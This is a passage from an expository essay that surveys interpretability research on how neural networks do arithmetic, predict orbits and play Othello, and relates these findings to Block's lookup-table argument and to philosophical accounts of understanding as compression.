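| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |

The largest circle is nearly enough to determine the answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the smallest circle, 94 and 95 are at opposite points.

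To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced its activity for the first number with the values that the fitted helix predicts. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

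Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. They found that the helices for both numbers go in and the helix for the sum comes out, but other methods of combining them could produce the same result. The sum's helix also influenced the answer less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this sum. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute has 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and people can describe many of them in a phrase. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features influenced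 which others, removed the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand. They then tested their interpretation by suppressing or exchanging features in the original model.

The graph for 36 + 59 contained two paths:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding a number near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to features for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 9 led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to features for a sum ending in 5.

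The nearest numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. The rough path can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer, and the model never has to carry a 1. For 36 + 49, the same last-digit feature would apply, and only the rough path would have to change.

The last-digit path works like a stored table of one-digit sums. Its feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text without a plus sign. In one example, a list of astronomical observations, a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. In another, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed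 to 1998. The replacement should have made little difference if the model had memorised the whole citation.

When researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

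### How the accounts fit together

The three accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, which makes it a wave with a period of 10. The neuron could also be part of a last-digit path. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found neurons of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, accounted for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Knocking them out lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%, while knocking out all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

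The 28 neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computed the sum on its own circle. Two neurons tracked whether the sum was odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, as we would expect if the circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers.

Feucht and colleagues also tested questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama added 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same neurons, and then converted 14 to February, even though there are only 12 months and a model could easily store the answers or use a circle of 12. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction usually produced 14 or 114. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had often added correctly. In 63% of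 these cases, copying the activity into an addition prompt produced the right sum.

Another follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), compared arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and as computer code. In three Llama models, the neurons mostly followed the same rules in all three forms, though less consistently for division.

### Memorisation or compression?

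Memorisation, as defined earlier, concerns particular training examples. A rule for all results between 150 and 180 isn't about any particular example, and neither is the rule that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. But both are stored facts about numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues describe their rules as memorised.

A full table of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 takes about 76,000 bits, because each answer is one of 199 possibilities. A table of last digits takes about 330 bits, because it has 100 entries with ten possible answers each. Each entry covers 100 of the 10,000 sums, and the table also gives the last digit for numbers of any length. Like the eight-row table in the parity task, it generalises because it ignores the parts of the input that don't matter. Storing it is a form of compression, although the model still needs the rough path to complete the answer.

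The collection of narrow rules compresses addition far less than a short program would, though it is still much smaller than a table of answers. There are about 500,000 sums with a result of up to 1,000, and a table of their answers would take about 5 million bits. If each of the 3,200 neurons took 40 bits to describe, the collection would take 128,000 bits. The real figure is probably higher, since the patterns fit the neurons only approximately and the exact strength of each neuron matters. The collection also has to grow if the model is to handle larger numbers, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 4,000.

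These models therefore don't fit neatly into either account. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes such findings as an "interacting plurality" of mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz also argue that simple heuristics persist alongside more general mechanisms.

### Removing directions that few texts share

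In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation throughout a model and found that removing it made the model worse at arithmetic. They sorted directions in the weights by curvature. A direction is a way of changing many weights together, and its curvature is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move that way.

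A memorised text usually has high curvature in some direction, because small changes to the weights stop the model from reproducing it. But different texts depend on different directions, so the directions used for memorised text look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised text and 0 for the rest. The average is 1 for the shared direction and only 0.1 for the other.

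Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 7B, a language model with public training data:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix, they recorded the activity coming in and the gradients at its output.
2. From these records they found the main patterns of activity and of gradients. Each pairing of an activity pattern with a gradient pattern defines one direction in the weights. Its estimated average curvature is the strength of one pattern times the strength of the other.
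3. In layers 23 to 25, they kept the directions with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

They then measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text to consult | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
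| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. After an earlier method, which learns from a list of texts to forget, the model could complete 6.0% of the passages but still 60% of the quotations. The edit needs no such list, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, by about 0.26 bits per token.

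They tried the same edit on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of those labels, down from 82%, and gave the true class for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in the addition networks of Liu and Lu, the stored wrong answers had been interfering with a pattern the network had learned.

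### Why arithmetic fell with the facts

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but got the final sum wrong, giving 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may depend on directions that other tasks rarely use. Either explanation would account for their finding that arithmetic relied on the low-curvature directions more than ordinary text did. They acknowledge that they are speculating about the cause, and that these directions could contain a precise structure such as the helix.

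Average curvature partly reflects how many texts depend on a direction. It will be low for a memorised passage, but it could also be low for a general method of addition if few texts require addition. The results for facts fit this reading. Accuracy barely changed for some of the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for rare ones, such as the head of a company. The model must have stored both kinds, so storage alone can't explain why accuracy fell so much more for the rare ones.

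A small error is also enough to make an arithmetic answer wrong. An edit that makes the model slightly less precise can change 95 to 94, as disabling the odd and even neurons did in Llama, whereas a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that arithmetic depends on specialised, easily disrupted parts of the model, but not that the model looks up memorised sums. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could test for memorisation by checking whether the edit causes more errors on sums that appear in the data than on sums that don't.

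### Newer and larger models

The evidence comes mostly from small or older models. Both 2026 follow-ups on addition used Llama models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not exist in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models of different sizes to learn different methods. A model that reads each digit as a separate token, such as Gemma 2 9B, also needs some way to combine the digits. The models in these studies did not need to do this for the numbers tested.

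The studies also mostly cover sums that a model answers in a single step. Newer models often write out long working first, which can replace one hard sum with several easy ones. The general finding that models mix approximate and exact methods may well apply to these models too, but the particular neurons, layers and periods will probably differ.

Tracing has limits even in the models researchers have studied. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their graphs describe the substitute model, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and take the attention patterns as given. According to Anthropic, analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from five organisations, including Google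 DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities. They list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems. Anthropic's interpretability team also reported in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

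## Predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity

When a network is too complicated to analyse part by part, researchers can teach it a second task and see what carries over from the first. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

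Good predictions don't show which regularity a network has compressed, because more than one may fit the same data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe a case in which even perfect data fit two laws. Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1. Its path is the same whether the star's pull is 1/r², as in Newton's law, or r, as with a spring, because both pulls equal 1 at that distance. However long we watch the planet, we can't tell which law applies. If we instead release it from rest at distance 2, the pull is 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the spring law, and the paths soon separate.

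### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The orbits varied widely in size and shape, so it was possible to distinguish Newton's law from the spring law using these data. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, assigned each bin a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its squared error one time step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. A hundred time steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

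Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. To test for this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer, which means they continued its training on a new task. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. Finally, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for short formulas that fit a set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions.

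| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

These formulas may reflect the search more than the network. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set. No planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula for sample 2 gives about 0.54 for every planet. The search probably found nothing that fit that sample and returned a near-constant instead. The experiment shows that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it gives little evidence of what they do follow.

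For comparison, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on a nearest-neighbour program given the true positions, velocities and masses. The search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. A program that only stores examples can therefore pass this test if it measures similarity in the right way. The test checks whether predictions depend on the right quantities, not whether a compact law produced them.

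### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some answers over others when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if a network treats two inputs as the same situation, it should give both the same answer on any new task it learns.

The simplest example is a counter that starts on the first of five squares and moves right, moves left or stays. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to square 3, while "right" leads to square 2. In each new task, every square has a random label, 0 or 1, and the network is given some of the labelled sequences. A network that keeps track of the square should give the two routes to square 3 the same label in every task, and give squares 2 and 3 different labels in about half the tasks. A transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, had both learned to predict legal moves without error. On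 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same square alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that end on different squares. The LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For orbits, the procedure was as follows:

1. Describe each point on an orbit by six numbers: the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses.
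2. Create 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer is a weighted sum of those six numbers.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how far apart their answers are for each pair of inputs.
5. Compare these distances with those from a simple model that receives the six numbers directly.

The distances didn't match. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

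One of the six numbers, the planet's own mass, is almost impossible to learn from its orbit, because a pebble in Earth's place would follow the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that a planet's mass made no difference, and in the larger test they supplied two known forces from each system. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, and supplied two known answers for each orbit. The new transformer still did poorly, and the search for a force law returned m₁/eʳ.

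### Is fine-tuning a fair test?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*The Observer Effect in World Models*, 2026) object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the transformer's weights fixed and trained only a linear probe, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits that differed from the training data.

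| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, the deeper layers carried less information about speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system. But Vafa and colleagues say the stars in their larger test ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so narrow data can't easily explain the five strange formulas.

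Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on simulated supernova explosions, which none of them predicted well. A linear probe for the gas's energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71 because the network learned during the test.

The linear probe has its own weakness, which is that it can find information in a network that the network doesn't use, as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out before this exchange. There is reason to expect this with orbits, because the star's pull is proportional to the change in a planet's movement from one step to the next and can be estimated from three successive positions. A network that predicts the next position accurately therefore holds most of what the probe needs, however it made the prediction.

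Vafa and colleagues also tested models without changing their weights. They gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force on it at ten of them. They asked the models to predict the remaining forces, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. This shows that models can also fail without fine-tuning, but these models had not trained specifically on orbits, and newer ones may do better.

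### Ellipses instead of forces

A network could also have learned a real law of planetary motion, but not the one the researchers tested for. Planets move in ellipses, so a network could fit an ellipse to the positions it has seen and continue the curve without calculating any forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found networks that seem to do this.

Liu and colleagues first looked for a simpler fault in the original transformer. Each step of a coordinate had its own token, so the network started with no information that step 3,000 is next to step 3,001. After training, the best linear probe of the tokens accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. They argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, and so can't compute gravity. But the transformer predicted positions very precisely, so it must have held better information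 about them in some other form.

They then trained new transformers directly on the coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. All the stars had the same mass. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received as input. The table gives the share of variation that a linear probe accounted for.

| Positions visible | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
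|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks that saw 100 positions predicted orbits better, because one noisy point hardly affects an ellipse fitted to many points. The ellipse was therefore the more useful regularity for this task.

A network that sees only two positions has little choice but to compute the force. With the units and time step in this experiment, the next position is approximately

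2 × current − previous − 0.04 × current/r³.

If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the formula gives (0.980, 0.199), the next point on a circle around the star. The term current/r³ is the star's pull. Restricting the network to two positions therefore gave the network part of Newton's answer.

The table also makes the result of Internò and colleagues harder to interpret. A correlation of 0.91 means that their probe accounted for about 83% of the variation in force. For the networks that encoded ellipses, the figure was about 90%. The experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but a transformer that continues ellipses could well produce the same correlation.

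Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can represent forces, which Vafa and colleagues had not denied. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said his group was asking whether models had so far moved from predictions to underlying laws, not whether they could.

### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence that a network can build a model of its subject comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, without giving it the board or the rules.

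The move the transformer rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another transformer without games that began with one opening, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It made illegal moves 0.02% of the time on the full range of games, so it can't have been repeating stored games.

Next, they trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time when reading from the network's best layer, but about 26% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might itself compute the board instead of finding it in the network.

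Later work largely answered this worry. A linear probe could read the board after all if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so to find a disc's colour, a probe has to combine its owner with whose turn it is. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour, for the same reason that no weighted sum solves parity. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network had no accurate board. Similarly, a network may represent a physical law in variables that researchers haven't thought of. The inductive-bias probe avoids this problem in Othello because it depends only on whether two games lead to the same board, however the network encodes it.

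Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board. They changed the network's activity until the probe read a board with one square altered, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach. This is stronger evidence than a readable board alone, and stronger than the evidence from linear probes for forces in the orbit networks.

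An Othello transformer scored poorly on the inductive-bias probe. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a network that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The transformer confused two different boards more often when they allowed the same moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks recover enough of the board to work out the legal moves, but not always the whole board.

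Another result in the same paper points the other way. The transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights, so it must have retained a good deal of information about the discs from its earlier training. The probe's tasks are more artificial because they give each board a random label unrelated to its discs. A network could represent the board accurately and still fit 100 such labels using some other feature of the games.

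### A board from many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives a common two-step description of the Othello network, in which the network updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Neither step has to be a compact algorithm. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found signs that the network does both steps with many small rules, each about one part of the board.

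Under one rule, if B4 and C4 already hold discs when a player places one on A4, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and individual neurons in three layers closely matched about 75% of them. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely available early in a game. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm.

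A reader of that report objected that any algorithm might look like this inside a transformer. An ordinary program can work through a game one move at a time, for up to 60 moves, but this transformer has only eight layers, so it has to make many checks at once. A list of those checks can look like unrelated rules. The reader proposed asking whether a short description could generate the whole list.

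The 1,036 patterns have a short description, because they all follow from the rule about trapping discs. But the network doesn't necessarily use that description. It has separate neurons for the same pattern in different places, and some of its rules are only usually right. So the network computes and uses an accurate representation of the board, but its method compresses the game much less than the rulebook does.

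### One picture, two networks

In all these experiments, two networks with different internal structures might give different answers on an input nobody has tried. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks whose outputs match almost everywhere. Each network draws a picture by returning a colour for each point, given the point's coordinates and distance from the centre. The finished picture therefore shows everything the network can do.

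One of the networks draws a butterfly. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while a program made small changes to the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to copy the butterfly, and the result looked nearly identical. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are UFOs Real?* that the two networks still differed inside. Each neuron's activity across all the points in the image also forms a picture. These pictures were simple and mostly symmetrical in the bred network, like the butterfly, but irregular and finely detailed in the trained one, with little symmetry.

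Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They call the bred network's structure a unified factored representation. For example, a unified network could work out one wing and use it for both sides, so that changing one weight changes both wings. A fractured network might draw each wing separately, and changing one weight could distort one wing and part of the body.

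*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference in terms of intervention. The networks match on the data we observe but respond differently when something inside them changes, which no test of the finished picture could reveal. This difference could matter when a network has to learn something new, since a fractured network would have to learn the same change several times.

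The butterfly comparison shows that low error doesn't guarantee a regular internal structure. It doesn't show that gradient descent always produces a fractured one, or that large language models have this problem. Both networks were tiny, and they developed differently. People guided one through many intermediate pictures, while the other was trained to copy a finished picture. Gradient descent can also produce regular structures, such as the very regular waves in the small transformers that learned modular addition.

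### Training a network to be regular

Kumar and colleagues had hinted that regular structure might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. In November 2026, Sheppard and colleagues reported a way to encourage it with gradient descent. They add a second network, an autoencoder they call a unified factored organizer, which learns to compress the main network's activity and then reconstruct it. They train the main network both to do its task and to make its activity easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Regular activity is easier to compress, so the second goal favours regularity without anyone specifying which kind.

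When a network trained this way drew the butterfly, its neurons' pictures followed the butterfly's shape more closely. Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on division modulo 97, the task on which Power and colleagues first reported grokking. With weight decay, the fastest version generalised in about a twelfth of the training steps that weight decay alone needed (the median of eight runs). Without weight decay, the method could reduce the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures count the transformer's training steps but exclude the helper's.

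The division result is better evidence than the butterfly example, because accuracy on unseen divisions doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what looks regular. It supports the idea that pressure to compress can help a network find a rule. But the method compresses activity, not weights, and compact activity alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything general. Modular division also has a neat rule to find. Sheppard and colleagues present language models as a subject for further research, and nobody knows what a unified representation would look like for most of what those models learn.

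## A lookup table that could hold a conversation, and what structure says about understanding

The two networks that draw the same butterfly differ only in their internal structure. Ned Block used a more extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that internal structure matters. He imagined a machine that converses as well as a person but looks up every reply in a list.

### Block's conversation machine

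Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways. The best-known version of this view comes from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But simple tricks can fool a judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter definition that doesn't involve a judge, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this definition.

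1. Programmers write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is finite, because there are only so many things anyone can type in an hour.
2. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers write them all as one person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line.
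4. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, types the fourth line of one of them, and continues in this way.

Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to someone who knows little about chess but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

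Block's argument excludes only one kind of process, so it doesn't imply that an intelligent being has to work the way people do. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He admitted that he couldn't say what the machine's processing lacked. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

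### How large the table would be

Suppose a conversation is 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words, and each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table with one entry per atom could cover every string of 17 tokens, but no more.

Most of these strings are gibberish, so a list of only the sensible ones would be shorter. At the 2.7 bits per token estimated earlier for Wikipedia, there are about 2²⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁸¹³ plausible texts of this length. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each. He also described a version that stores only one reply to each possible history. If the other person types half of the 1,000 tokens and can type anything, that version needs about 10²³⁴⁹ branches. All these tables are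 far too large to build.

Stuart Shieber argued in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that we should ask what a physically possible machine could do. He calculated how much information a region of space can hold and how quickly a machine could retrieve it. His summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reports that a memorising machine could pass a Turing Test lasting at most a few seconds.

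Block had already answered this kind of objection. A definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, so one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we would reject it even if we had no better one.

Block's machine refutes a definition, but Shieber's calculation is more useful for judging a neural network because it concerns evidence. It implies that any machine we can build that converses sensibly for an hour is not a complete table of conversations, and this applies to every network we test, since each one can be built.

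But a system can be far smaller than a complete table and still store everything it was trained on, as the nearest-neighbour program for handwritten digits did. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's.

### Testing for a smaller table

Beckmann and Queloz point out that people who think language models only match surface patterns in effect regard them as approximations of Block's machine. The natural test is to give a model a problem whose answer it can't have stored, as 13 × 12 would be for a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12.

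*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes such a test by Patel and Pavlick. They showed a language model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. Then they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%. If it had been relying on pairs of codes and names memorised from the web, the rotation should have lowered its score.

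Some critics reply that a model can look things up approximately. Yetman gives the example of a translation program that groups words by the pairs of letters they contain. The program has stored "kitten" with the French word *chaton*, so it also gives *chaton* for "kitty", which it has never seen. Yetman answers that such a program already represents features of its input, so approximate lookup isn't an alternative to representation. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that the program represents the right features. "Kitchen" shares three pairs of letters with "kitten", so the program might well translate it as *chaton* too.

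### From generalising to understanding

We can now set out the argument that leads from test scores to understanding.

1. A network answers correctly on many inputs it has never seen.
2. It can't have stored all those answers, so it must have compressed what it learned.
3. Nothing can compress data without exploiting some structure in them, so the network has found structure.
4. A system that has found the structure of a subject understands that subject.

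A network that generalises compresses the table of all possible answers, but it may not compress its training data. The nearest-neighbour program, for example, generalises while storing all of its training data.

Inferring structure from compression is safer, because random data can almost never be compressed. But the structure could be any regularity, including one that has little to do with the subject. The last step, from structure to understanding, depends on what understanding is, which philosophers define in several ways.

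### What compression has to do with understanding

Some researchers equate understanding with compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and Queloz and Beckmann (2026) trace that line through computer science and AI research in *Why We Care About Understanding*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended a similar idea with the example of a detective story. He argues that a model has to keep track of the clues, lies and motives to predict who committed the crime, since giving the same answer for every story won't work.

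The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld gave a more careful version in 2018. On his account, people understand something to the extent that they have a representation of it and can use that representation to get useful information from a shorter description. A short description that doesn't help with anything wouldn't count.

Freeborn considers compression necessary for understanding but not sufficient. He also requires robustness, meaning that the system's predictions should stay right when we change things that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph. The system must also be able to derive the answer itself. If a researcher can extract the answer only by attaching a probe after training, the network carries the information but doesn't understand it in his sense. By this standard, reading the force on a planet from the activity of a network trained on orbits isn't enough to show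 that the network understands force.

For Queloz and Beckmann, a system understands a subject if it has an internal model of how the parts of the subject are related, and the model helps it predict and compress data about the subject. Compression is a by-product of the model, because the system needn't store what it can predict. For example, someone who knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain can record the day's weather by noting when the rain began.

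Their main example is astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over two decades, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. From a few observations of Venus, Kepler could work out where it would be on later days. Isaac Newton's theory explained these laws and also covered moons, comets and falling objects. Freeborn continues the story with Carl Friedrich Gauss. A field that spreads out evenly from a point has to cover a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, which would explain why gravity weakens at that rate.

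Suppose a stenographer copies Brahe's records in shorthand. The book is much shorter, but it doesn't help anyone predict where Venus will be. Kepler and the stenographer compressed the same data, but Kepler used regularities in how planets move, while the stenographer used regularities in how Brahe wrote. Someone who identifies understanding with compression could answer that the stenographer understands Brahe's notation. Queloz and Beckmann almost agree, since they think all compression reflects sensitivity to some structure. The two views are therefore closer than they seem, and on either one the important question about a neural network is which structure it used to compress its data.

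### Why human understanding is so compact

Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people prefer short laws to long lists of exceptions. They propose that a good internal model keeps the following sum small:

L(D | M) + λ × L(M).

This is the description length from the first section, except that D here stands for future data and λ sets how much simplicity matters. People have limited memories, which favours simple models. They also have to show others that they know what they are doing and teach what they know, and both are easier with a rule that takes a minute to explain than with one that takes a year.

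A neural network is under much less of this pressure, because ordinary training largely ignores L(M). Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. The language models with sparse weights fit this explanation, since their circuits became easier to read once researchers added a pressure towards simplicity. On this account, a network that people can't read may still have understanding.

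### Understanding as competence

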